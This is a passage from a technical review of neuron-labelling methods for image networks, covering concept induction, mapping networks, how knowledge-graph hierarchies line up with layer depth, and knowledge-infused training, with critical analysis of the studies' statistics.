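The main study is Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a ResNet to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and skyscraper, which it did with 86% accuracy. They then studied its dense layer, the last one before the output. Each of the layer's 64 neurons produces one number for the whole image rather than a map. The procedure has six steps:

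1. Run 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, through the network and record each neuron's activation.
2. For each neuron, put the images that reach at least 80% of its maximum activation in the positive set and those that reach at most 20% in the negative set. Leave out the rest.
3. Match the name of every annotated object, letter for letter, to a class in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.
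4. Run ECII and take the expression with the highest coverage as the neuron's label.
5. Search Google Images for the label and run four-fifths of the images found through the network. Count the label as confirmed if at least 80% of them activate the neuron.
6. Use the remaining fifth for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks images by activation and checks whether those found with the neuron's label tend to rank above those found with other labels.

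Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90, so images with activations of at least 8.72 counted as positive and those at or below 2.18 as negative. ECII's best expression was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. Of 186 new crosswalk images, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, which confirmed the label. The 47 crosswalk images kept for the statistical test had a mean activation of 4.17, compared with 0.67 for images found with other labels.

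*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, defines "activate" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the published numbers rule out that definition. The study reports that 43 of the 47 crosswalk images activated neuron 1. If all 43 had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the mean across the 47 images would have been at least 7.98, and the published mean is lower. A follow-up, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), lists the same percentages for other neurons under "above 0". So a label counts as confirmed if 80% of its images produce any activation at all, which is a much weaker requirement.

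### How many labels passed

Fourteen of the 64 neurons were never active. Twenty of the labels for the other 50 were confirmed, and all of those except "building" passed the Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level.

All 50 labels had a coverage above 0.96, including the 30 that failed. The label "paper towels and jar" scored 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images found using that label activated the neuron. Coverage therefore barely distinguished good labels from bad ones, as one would expect if the negative sets were much larger than the positive ones. Dalal and colleagues mention the F-measure as a possible replacement. One version of it, the F1-score, is among the five scores that passed both of Oikarinen's checks.

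The image search may have caused some failures. In their first study, Dalal and colleagues found that searching for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. Many of the crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, while the network had learned from photographs.

Dalal's team also named the same neurons with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 the object annotations of strongly and weakly activating images and asked what distinguished the strongly activating ones.

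| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons whose label also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, because it produced the largest number of distinct labels. They argue that counting a repeated label several times adds no insight. But a network may have several neurons for bathrooms, in which case they should share a name. GPT-4 did better if the aim is to name as many neurons as possible, but its labels were often close to the network's own output categories, such as "bathroom" and "living room", so they added little to what the output already shows.

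In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) report that people also found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than ECII's, though they preferred explanations written by other people to both. Their main argument for ECII is that anyone can follow its reasoning, whereas GPT-4 and CLIP are themselves networks that nobody fully understands. This helps if someone needs to find out where a name came from, but it doesn't make the name more likely to be right.

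In a further test in the 2024 study, the researchers trained a classifier for each concept to tell images with the concept from images without it, using the activations of all 64 neurons in the layer. Average accuracy was about 92% for concepts from both concept induction and CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4. Only 6% of fire hydrant images activated the neuron that ECII had labelled "fire hydrant", compared with 13% of other images. Yet the classifier recognised fire hydrant images with at least 92% accuracy, so the layer held information about fire hydrants that was not in that neuron.

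### Neurons that respond to much more than their label

The rule for confirming a label ignores how often other images activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues report this separately, using the images they had found for all the other labels. Six of the 20 confirmed neurons show the range:

| Neuron | Label | Images of the label that activate it | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
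| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 89% | 16% |
| 16 | mountain and bushes | 87% | 25% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 89% | 29% |
| 54 | skyscraper | 99% | 70% |
| 0 | building | 89% | 72% |
| 43 | central reservation | 96% | 85% |

Across all 20, the second figure averages 56%. Almost any label would pass for a neuron that is active on 85% of unrelated images. For example, ECII's third choice for neuron 43, "mountain", was also confirmed, with 99%. Neuron 54 passed both as "skyscraper" and as "hedgerow and hedge", ECII's third choice. Both alternative labels also passed the Mann–Whitney test, which requires only that a neuron's activation tends to be higher for its own label than for the mixture of other images. An active neuron can pass with several unrelated labels.

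It also can't show how broad a label should be. GPT-4 called neuron 1 "street scene", and 92% of street scenes activated it, along with 30% of other images. The figures for "crosswalk" are nearly the same. Some of the other images that activated neuron 1 came from searches for central reservations, cars on roads and fire hydrants, so "street scene" may well be the better name. Deciding between the two would require photographs of streets without crosswalks.

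Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler point out in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* that the earlier evidence came from a single example. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) therefore repeated the procedure with a different network and a different collection of scenes in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed 32 of 64 labels, and 29 of those passed the statistical test. The procedure carries over to a second network, but its main weakness remains, since images that didn't match their labels still activated the 32 neurons 53% of the time on average. The group has since begun to apply the analysis to text in Das, Dalal and Hitzler, *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*.

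### Error margins and groups of neurons

Dalal and colleagues accept that false alarms are a problem for anyone who wants to read off what a network has detected, and they offer two remedies in their error-margin study.

One way to reduce false alarms is to ignore weak activations. Requiring the "crosswalk" neuron to exceed 20% of its maximum activation cuts false alarms from 28% of other images to 7%, and a threshold of 40% cuts them to 1.5%. But a higher threshold also misses more crosswalks. The median activation for the 47 crosswalk images in the earlier test was 4.13, or 38% of the maximum, so a threshold of 40% would have missed more than half of them.

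The other is to require several neurons with related labels to be active together:

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

Using groups of neurons works better, which fits what Fong and Vedaldi found when they combined neurons to recognise a concept. It also means giving up the idea that a single neuron is enough. Because 64 neurons can form $2^{64}$ groups, Dalal and colleagues tried only those whose labels were related.

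They call the false-alarm rate a label's "error margin". For "buffet" it is 12.4% at the 20% threshold, and they conclude that when neuron 62 exceeds this threshold, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because the error margin is the chance of a detection when there is no buffet. The chance that a detection is wrong, which is what a user wants to know, also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet, the neuron would exceed the threshold on 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 photographs, and on at most 10 real buffets, so more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

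To test the margins on different photographs, the researchers paid people to complete the annotations of 1,050 ADE20K images. The false-alarm rate was significantly lower on these images than on the Google images for 72 of 132 combinations of label and threshold. It was higher for "buffet", at 26% compared with 12.4%. So the margins are useful as rough estimates, but users would have to remeasure them for each new kind of photograph.

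### What the annotations and the hierarchy leave out

Although the hierarchy has 2 million classes, the only ones that can describe an image are those of the objects annotators listed in it and the broader classes above them. Most of the confirmed labels are object names, such as "crosswalk" and "road", which a flat list could also have supplied. The hierarchy's main advantage in principle is that it can find the right broader class, but the results show little evidence of this.

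Missing annotations cause a different problem, because ECII treats an image as having no lamp if nobody listed one. Dalal's team found ADE20K's lists too incomplete for their error-margin study. The annotations they used also omit colour, contrast and the position of lines and round shapes. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that such properties may be what activates a neuron, and suggest building a knowledge base that includes them. Without one, the method could not have described the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

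The hierarchy also contains only "is a" links. Five of the confirmed labels in the 2024 study were "shower stall and cistern", "lid and soap dispenser", "tap and crapper", "flusher and soap dish", and "shower stall and screen door". Most people would say all five neurons respond to bathrooms, and GPT-4 gave four of them a name containing "bathroom". ECII couldn't generalise from the objects to "bathroom", because a shower is found in a bathroom, which is closer to a "part of" link than an "is a" link. For neurons that respond to scenes, a hierarchy of "is a" links seems to be the wrong part of the knowledge graph to search.

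### Why the last hidden layer is a special case

Dalal and colleagues chose the dense layer because they expected late layers to respond to objects, which suit their hierarchy best. That is a sensible place to try the method first, but the studies therefore assume the complexity claim and cannot test it.

The layer is also only one step away from the scores for the ten scenes, so its neurons may reflect the categories the network had to learn more than any intermediate concept. In the repeat study, six of the 32 confirmed neurons were labelled "snowy mountain", which was one of the ten scene types. A network trained on other scenes would probably have produced different names. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026), from the same group, begins to address the choice of layer by studying three depths.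 It also uses measured properties of the image instead of object annotations.

None of these tests shows that the network uses the crosswalk neuron to recognise streets, or that the neuron responds to the stripes rather than the tarmac around them. As with the bed neuron, finding out would take ablation and edited photographs.

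## Whether the levels of a knowledge graph line up with layers

Hitzler's group named neurons in one late layer. In *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models* (2020), Futia and Vetrò propose a more ambitious approach, which they call "knowledge matching". It would map a network's inputs, hidden units, layers and outputs to the items of a knowledge graph or the concepts and relations of an ontology.

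The proposal aims to explain networks to people who know nothing about them. Experts in biology, finance and law already write ontologies in the vocabulary of their fields, and programs can search these ontologies to answer follow-up questions. The proposal comes from a position paper that reviews other people's work and contains no experiments. One of its examples links the objects in an image to an ontology and uses concept induction to explain the network's final output, without examining the hidden layers.

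Matching a unit with an item assumes the single-neuron claim. Matching a layer with a level of the graph also assumes that the neurons in that layer respond to things at roughly the same level, and that neurons in other layers respond to things at other levels. Futia and Vetrò don't say which items belong with which layers. Assigning items to layers requires a way to order them, and a knowledge graph contains at least two such orderings.

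### Two meanings of "more abstract"

"Part of" links "wheel" to "car", and "is a" links "car" to "vehicle", though people might call each term more abstract than the one before.

A network that recognises cars by their wheels has to detect the wheels first, but an "is a" link imposes no such order. Suppose a layer has computed three numbers for a photograph: $W$ for wheels, $B$ for an open load bed and $F$ for fur. Each is 1 if the thing is present and 0 if it isn't. The next layer could then compute

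$$\text{vehicle} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W - F), \quad \text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W - B), \quad \text{lorry} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W + B - 1)$$

| Photograph | W | B | F | Vehicle | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lorry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this network, "vehicle", "car" and "lorry" all appear in the same layer. Another network could compute "vehicle" one layer later by adding "car" and "lorry", and a third could compute it earlier from the wheels alone. All three would give the same answers. A network that only has to tell cars from lorries might never compute "vehicle".

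The "is a" links in most knowledge graphs also group things by meaning rather than appearance. *Aligning Visual and Lexical Semantics* (2022) describes how to build a hierarchy from visible differences instead. The hierarchy divides musical instruments by how they make sound, such as with taut strings or a pipe, and then divides stringed instruments by the number of strings, which is six for a guitar and thirteen for a koto. A second hierarchy, made of words, matches the visual one item by item. In this example, the narrower categories depend on finer details, so a network might need more processing to separate a guitar from a koto than to tell that both have strings.

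### Broad groups become separable first

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues looked for this order in networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns in an "is a" hierarchy. The networks received no information about the hierarchy during training, yet more than 98% of their errors were mix-ups between two natural objects or between two artefacts.

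Alsallakh's team trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer at a time. They scored its answers by group, so a poodle labelled as a spaniel still counted as a correctly recognised dog. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, but separating narrow groups required deeper layers. AlexNet learned in a similar order during training. It could distinguish natural objects from artefacts after one pass through the training photographs, and it learned finer distinctions later.

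So these networks go from general to specific, the reverse of an order that ends in the most general concepts. But broad groups are also easier to get right. If 1,000 categories were split evenly into two groups, guessing would pick the right group half the time and the right category 0.1% of the time. Separating natural objects from artefacts takes far less information than separating dog breeds, and some of that information could come from typical backgrounds. High group accuracy in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents anything like the concept "natural object".

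Alsallakh and colleagues also looked for single neurons that respond to a group. Their score for a neuron is

$$R = \frac{\text{lower quartile of its responses to images in the group}}{\text{upper quartile of its responses to all other images}}$$

If three-quarters of the images of wheeled vehicles produce a response above 6 and three-quarters of the other images produce a response below 2, the score is 3. In GoogLeNet, no neuron in the early layer inception-1 responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some in the later layer inception-6 did. Some neurons that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals, because they detect a pose the two groups share.

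However, the levels of WordNet do not line up neatly with GoogLeNet's layers. Inception-6 also contains a neuron for red objects, which helps the network recognise strawberries, so one layer has neurons for both a simple colour and a broad category. For "devices", the team found no neuron that responded clearly differently inside and outside the group, presumably because devices look so varied.

Categories at the bottom of the hierarchy also differ in how many layers the network needs to recognise them. Alsallakh and colleagues could recognise ping-pong balls and horizontal bars more accurately from GoogLeNet's middle layers than from its output. Similar dog breeds, however, seem to benefit from more layers. How early the network can tell a category apart from others may depend more on how closely it resembles them than on its level in WordNet.

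The team also built the broad-to-fine order into AlexNet's training, and the share of photographs whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. The order can therefore be useful, but this result doesn't show whether networks follow it when they aren't made to.

### Several levels of a hierarchy in one layer

*Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu, 2022) used WordNet to extend Network Dissection. If a photograph has outlines for a dog and a cat, the program merges them into an outline for "animal", a label no annotator had used. This increased the number of object concepts in Broden from 672 to 1,177.

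They examined the last layers of three networks trained to recognise scenes. In one late layer of a ResNet-18, they found mixtures of neurons that matched "animal", "vertebrate" and "placental" (a mammal whose young develop with a placenta). Every placental is a vertebrate and every vertebrate is an animal, so this single layer matched three levels of the same branch. A later layer also matched "animal" and "placental".

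This is evidence against the idea that each layer corresponds to one level of the graph, with two reservations. If most of the outlined animals are dogs, cats, horses and the like, the three concepts cover almost the same pixels, and one pattern of activations could match them all. The study also covered only late layers, so it cannot show whether broader concepts appear earlier.

Single neurons pose a further problem, because a neuron's best name can depend on how it is scored. Massidda and Bacciu scored each neuron by IoU and by the share of a concept's pixels on which the neuron is active. The best name for neuron 196 in a ResNet-18 was "house" by IoU (0.098), followed by "shelter" and "building". It was "bandstand" by the second score (0.63), followed by "pavilion" and "shed". In general, the second score favours more specialised concepts.

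Suppose, for example, that a neuron is active on 100 pixels, including 60 of the 400 that houses cover and 7 of the 10 that bandstands cover.

| Label | IoU | Share of the concept's pixels that are active |
|---|---|---|
| House | 60/440 ≈ 0.14 | 60/400 = 0.15 |
| Bandstand | 7/103 ≈ 0.07 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

A researcher who used these names to place the neuron in a hierarchy would put it at a different level depending on the score.

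WordNet can still help find groups of neurons that work together. Massidda and Bacciu linked 27 neurons in AlexNet whose labels ranged from "clothing" to "jersey". Removing them lowered accuracy on clothing shops by 8 percentage points, on gift shops by 6 and on dressing rooms by 5. Removing only the neurons for "jersey", the group's most common concept, lowered accuracy less, but there were fewer of them.

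### Reading concepts with mapping networks

A concept may be present in a layer without having a neuron of its own. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, therefore train a small classifier, called a mapping network, for each concept in an ontology. Each classifier takes activations from a trained network, which stays unchanged, and outputs whether the concept is present.

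They tested the method on drawings of trains, for which they wrote an ontology. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and one with other shapes inside is a freight wagon. A train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and a train of "type A" is either a war train or an empty one. Three networks each learned to recognise one type of train, A, B or C, with about 99% accuracy. Their training labels covered only the train's type, not wagons or war trains.

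The mapping networks had either one neuron or three small layers, and each learned from 800 labelled drawings. They generally worked best for concepts relevant to the task of the network they were reading, meaning that knowing whether the concept applied could sometimes settle the answer. They could not detect from any of the three networks whether a train had an open-roofed car, which was irrelevant to all three tasks. An ontology may therefore contain many correct concepts that cannot be read from a given network because its task does not require them.

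Most of these experiments used activations from the dense layers near the output. To find which activations each concept needs, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search called Input Reduce:

1. Start with all the neurons in the last layer and train a mapping network on them.
2. Drop the least useful fifth of the neurons, train again, and repeat, keeping track of the set that works best.
3. Add the neurons of the layer before to that set and repeat step 2.
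4. Stop at the first layer that brings no improvement.

On average, 5% of the roughly 10,500 activations gave about the same accuracy as all of them. Two activations were enough to recognise empty trains in the type A network, but recognising freight wagons in the type B network required 2,374. All four concepts tested in the type B network needed more than 500, so how widely a concept is spread across activations depends on the network as well as the concept.

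Input Reduce is better at finding a small, sufficient set of neurons than at finding where a concept first appears. It starts at the output and may stop before reaching the early layers. If a concept is equally easy to read from a late layer and an early one, the search will usually return neurons from the late one.

In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) instead searched the type A network for single neurons whose activations clearly differ when a concept is present. Most of these neurons were in the dense layers, and those for more abstract and complex concepts were in the later dense layers.

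This fits a "part of" order, since a network that recognises war trains by their cars has to detect the cars first. It may also fit an "is a" order that runs from specific to general, because a war train is one kind of type A train, and type A is the output. Alsallakh's team found the opposite direction, from general to specific, in ImageNet networks, which output specific categories. The direction may therefore depend on which level of the hierarchy the network has to output.

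### A readable concept may go unused

Reading a concept from a layer does not prove that the network uses it. Suppose one neuron detects passenger cars in a train and another measures the train's length, but every weight leading out of the second neuron is zero. A mapping network could read the length perfectly, yet the length would have no effect on the original network's answer.

In the experiments on trains, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could read "long train" from the type C network, although the concept is irrelevant to type C. They attribute this to the drawings, in which most type C trains happen to be long. The network may have learned to use length as a shortcut, or it may only register something that tends to accompany length, and reading the concept cannot show which.

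A mapping network can also compute part of a concept itself. In the ontology, a train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train. If a layer encodes the number of freight wagons, a mapping network can check whether there are at least two, even if the main network never does. A more powerful mapping network may therefore find a concept in an earlier layer, so comparing the depths at which concepts are found makes sense only if the mapping networks have the same design.

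In the 2021 study, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite combined the readings with the ontology to justify the network's answers. For example, a train is of type B because it is long and a freight train, and every train that is both is of type B. All the justifications relied only on correctly read concepts for 86–94% of images, depending on the network. These percentages measure whether the readings were correct, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite accept that the network may have reached its answer in some other way. They compare the justifications to people rationalising a choice when asked to explain it.

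Their 2025 study tests whether the network uses a concept by changing activations. Suppose a train has a passenger car but no reinforced car, and is not of type A. The experimenters set the neurons for "reinforced car" to the values they typically have when one is present. According to the ontology, the train is now a war train, so the network's answer should change to type A.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried this with four concepts, adding and removing each one by changing 11 to 21 neurons at a time. When the ontology predicted a different answer, the network gave it in 91–100% of cases. When the ontology predicted no change, the answer stayed the same in 98–100%. This is good evidence that those neurons influence the answer in the way their names suggest. But the test depends on an ontology that defines each type of train exactly. Few knowledge graphs of everyday things could predict how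 a scene classifier's answer should change if it detected another refrigerator.

### Three depths in four image networks

Dalal and colleagues' November 2026 study of networks trained on farm and flower photographs is the largest comparison of depths. The researchers applied concept induction to measurements of the image, using five collections of photographs and four network designs (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16). In each network, they chose three layers, which they called "mid", "mid-deep" and "deep".

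Instead of whole photographs, they used patches of 20×20 pixels from the centre and the four corners, enlarged to the size the networks normally take. Most of these patches show little besides background. Earlier work had found that networks could often classify them anyway. In a collection with two categories, for example, they were right about 91% of the time. The new study asked what the neurons respond to in such patches:

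1. Run the patches through the network and average each neuron's map into one number.
2. Choose 50 neurons per layer. Discard the quarter whose activations vary least, keep the 100 most closely correlated with the network's confidence, and take the 50 of these that vary most.
3. Measure 338 properties of each patch, in 13 families such as edges, texture and brightness.
4. Divide the range of each measurement into intervals and record in a knowledge graph which interval each patch falls into. For example, a value of 0.1225 belongs to the interval from 0.105 to 0.150.
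5. For each neuron and family, use concept induction to find an expression for the strongly activating patches.
6. Test the expression on the 30% of patches kept aside for this purpose.

An expression passed if patches that fit it activated the neuron significantly more than other patches did, and if the difference was large enough. To measure the difference, the researchers used Cliff's delta, which compares every fitting patch with every other patch:

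$$\delta = \frac{\text{pairs where the fitting patch activates the neuron more} - \text{pairs where it activates it less}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the fitting patch has the higher activation in 70% of pairs and the lower one in 30%, $\delta$ is 0.4. If the split is 60% to 40%, $\delta$ is 0.2. The study required a $\delta$ of at least 0.33.

The search produced an expression for 77,027 of the 105,000 combinations of neuron, family and set of patches, and 48,013 could be tested statistically. Of these, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. About 9,000 more were statistically significant, but the difference was too small for them to pass.

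The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the mid layers to 26.9% in the mid-deep layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. It also fell within families that the researchers tested at all three depths:

| Family of measurements | Mid | Mid-deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 64.5% | no result | no result |
| Gabor filters (stripes of various widths and angles) | 60.9% | no result | no result |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast and direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
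| Chebyshev–Fourier (coarse and fine patterns) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Brightness statistics for parts of the patch | 17.5% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Objects (number, size and position of separate shapes) | no result | no result | 8.5% |

These results are consistent with the claim that later neurons respond to more complex things, because simple measurements of texture and brightness should then predict their activations less well. But the falling pass rate does not show that later neurons are harder to name or that knowledge graphs describe middle layers best.

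### Why the deep layers could hardly score well

The knowledge graph had no names for leaves, flowers, diseases or weeds. Even its "objects" family only counted and measured separate shapes, without identifying them. A deep neuron that responded perfectly to diseased leaves could therefore fail every test. The small patches add to the problem, since most contain little of the plant that the deep neurons may have learned to recognise.

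The graph's hierarchy doesn't help test the classification claim either. It places each interval under its measurement, so its "is a" links only connect a narrow range of values to the full range. The hierarchy has no level for "plant" or "crop".

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet also influenced which families each layer could match, because Dalal and colleagues asked it which to test at each layer, based on what neurons at that depth should respond to. The study ran 84 of the 156 possible combinations of layer and family. The model's choices built the expected order of features into the experiment, with edges tested only in mid layers and shapes reported only for deep ones. The study never tested colour, because the model recommended it only for the early layers, which the study had left out.

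This choice can lower a deep layer's overall rate even if its neurons are just as easy to describe. Suppose a mid layer and a deep layer both have a 50% pass rate for texture. The mid layer is also tested on edges, with a rate of 65%, and the deep layer on shapes, with a rate of 10%. Given equal numbers of tests, the mid layer averages 57.5% and the deep layer 30%. In the real study, the overall rate fell by about seven-tenths. This choice can explain only part of that decline, because the rate for Tamura texture also fell, by about two-fifths.

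Leaving out the early layers also makes it uncertain where the success rate peaks. The abstract reports the most successes at "intermediate depths", but the mid layer was the earliest one tested. The success rate might be even higher in earlier layers, where many neurons respond to edges and colours.

The selection of neurons was also far stricter in some layers than in others. Fifty neurons are about a fifth of the 256 in VGG16's mid layer, but only 2.4% of the 2,048 in ResNet50V2's deep layer. The researchers chose them partly for their correlation with the network's confidence, so the pass rates describe selected neurons.

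A match in this study is weak evidence that a network uses the matched feature. The networks' accuracy was 41 percentage points above chance on patches from one collection and only 0.7 points above chance on patches from another, yet the pass rates were almost the same, 29% and 28%. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not show which features influence the answer, and suggest changing the features to find out.

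### What a fair comparison across depths would need

A fair comparison would use the same graph for every layer, with names for edges, colours, textures, parts, objects and broader categories, and would test every item at every layer. It would include either all the neurons in a layer or a random sample. The images would need to show whole objects as well as patches, so that late neurons can respond to what they learned to recognise.

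The tests would also have to be equally difficult. To compare broad categories with narrow ones, researchers could test both with two-way choices, such as "animal or vehicle" and "poodle or spaniel", using the same number of images for each option. Guessing would then be right half the time in both cases. The classifiers trained on each layer's activations would need the same design and the same amount of training data. Researchers could also repeat the tests on an untrained copy of the network to measure how much of any pattern comes from the architecture alone.

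Testing the two orders separately would require a graph with both "part of" and "is a" links. For each link, researchers could find the earliest layer from which they can reliably read each of the two linked items. If wheels usually become readable before cars, that would support a "part of" order. If "vehicle" becomes readable before "car" about as often as after it, the levels of the "is a" hierarchy do not match the layers. Researchers could then remove or change the neurons for wheels and check whether the network still recognises cars.

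## Training a network with a knowledge graph inside its layers

Researchers use concept induction and mapping networks to look for concepts in a network that has finished training, but the concepts may not be there. Some researchers instead change the training so that chosen layers or neurons match concepts from the start. This makes labels easier to apply, but a neuron labelled "airplane" in advance may not detect aeroplanes.

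### Shallow, semi-deep and deep infusion

Kursuncu, Gaur and Sheth (2020), in *Knowledge Infused Learning (K-IL)*, propose feeding information from a knowledge graph into a network's hidden layers as it learns. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, describe three degrees of this "knowledge infusion":

- Shallow infusion adds simple knowledge at the edge of the network, usually by adjusting its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words.
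- Semi-deep infusion uses the graph to guide learning, for example through attention. In one medical system, "causes" links in a graph help to set how much attention the network pays to each event in a patient's record.
- Deep infusion gives each layer knowledge at its own level of abstraction.

Only deep infusion depends on what each layer responds to, because someone has to match parts of the graph to layers. The graph's "is a" links don't determine that match. Kursuncu and colleagues list when to infuse knowledge and how much to infuse among their open research questions.

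### Measuring what a layer lacks and supplying it

Their proposal has two main functions. The knowledge-aware loss function measures how far a layer's output is from the graph, and the knowledge modulation function changes the output to reduce the gap. In the version they work out in detail, both act just before the output layer of a language network:

1. Select the part of the graph that is relevant to the task and turn it into a list of numbers, $K_e$.
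2. Measure the difference between $K_e$ and the last hidden layer's output, $h_T$.
3. Combine $h_T$ with $K_e$, and adjust a set of weights $W$ to reduce the difference.
4. Multiply the result by these weights.

The loss function is

$$\min D_{KL}(h_T \,\|\, K_e) \quad \text{such that} \quad D_{KL}(h_T \,\|\, K_e) < D_{KL}(h_{T-1} \,\|\, K_e)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $h_{T-1}$ is the output of the layer before. The condition requires the last layer to be closer to the graph than its predecessor. The modulation function is

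$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla \text{K-LF}, \qquad M_T = h_T \odot W$$

where $\nabla \text{K-LF}$ is the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.

Suppose the lists have only two entries, for "medication" and "side effect", and the graph gives them equal weight, (0.5, 0.5). If the second-to-last layer gives (0.9, 0.1) and the last gives (0.8, 0.2), their divergences from the graph are about 0.37 and 0.19, so the condition holds. Multiplying the last layer's entries by weights of 1 and 2 would then turn (0.8, 0.2) into (0.8, 0.4), which strengthens "side effect", the concept that was too weak compared with the graph.

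Real entries are positions in an embedding, where a word's meaning is spread over the whole list, so individual entries have no such names. A layer could therefore match $K_e$ closely even if none of its neurons can be named.

In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) extend the idea to every layer. After each round of training, a program would compare each layer's output with the graph, list the concepts the layer was learning and supply what was missing. They call the ability to assess a network this way "knowledge-infused interpretability". The method would describe each layer as a whole rather than name its neurons.

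Neither article tests the two functions. Gaur and colleagues give illustrations, such as tracing a student's mistake about projectile motion to a weakness in quadratic equations. Kursuncu and colleagues report a fall in false alarms from 13% to 2.5%, but that result comes from earlier work on mental-health posts on Reddit, in which they reweighted word embeddings, a form of shallow infusion. Later in the paper they say the earlier work reduced false alarms by 30%, but a fall from 13% to 2.5% is a reduction of about 80%.

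### Infusing knowledge into transformers

Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Infused Self Attention Transformers*, built all three degrees of infusion into several language models. They turned each word's entries in two knowledge graphs, ConceptNet and WordNet, into a vector. They then added these vectors to the model's own token vectors, and added the similarities between them to its attention scores. The best results came from XLNet, a transformer from 2019:

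| Version | Where the graph information goes | Average accuracy on five language tasks | Accuracy on MNLI, one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet alone | nowhere | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| Shallow | token vectors in the first block | 81.4% | 75.3% |
| Semi-deep | token vectors and attention in the first block | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Deep | token vectors and attention in every block | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Infusing knowledge into the first block alone produced about four-fifths of the average gain. Extending the infusion to every block produced the rest, mostly on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the other four tasks, the extension added at most 1.8 percentage points.

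Deep infusion is relevant here because it could match knowledge to each block's level of abstraction. This "deep" version doesn't do that, since every block receives the same graph vectors. Roy and colleagues leave choosing different knowledge for different blocks to future work.

The accuracy gains also don't show that the model became easier to interpret. Roy and colleagues worry that a model might exploit statistical quirks in the added information, so they use two further measures. One combines the model's accuracy with how well the graph vectors predict missing links in the graph, and the other is accuracy after training on less data. Neither measures whether people can interpret a layer more easily. Adding meaningless vectors in the same places would at least help show how much of the gain comes from the graph's content.

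### Building parts and architectural styles

A more concrete test comes from Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*. Their network classifies photographs of historic façades as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. Art experts labelled 1,092 photographs with the style and with 14 kinds of architectural element. A small knowledge graph records which elements are typical of which style:

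- horseshoe arch – typical of – Hispanic-Muslim
- pointed arch – typical of – Gothic
- rounded arch – typical of – Renaissance and Baroque

The network's detector finds the elements and produces one number for each of the 14 kinds. Each number reflects how many elements of that kind it found and how confidently. A small classifier then chooses the style from these numbers alone.

During training, a method called SHAP divides each prediction among the elements, giving each a share $S$ that is positive if the element raised the score for a style and negative if it lowered it. The program compares the shares for the building's true style with the graph. With $K = 1$ for an element that is typical of the style and $K = -1$ for one that isn't, the penalty for a detected element is

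$$\beta = \max(0,\; -K \times S)$$

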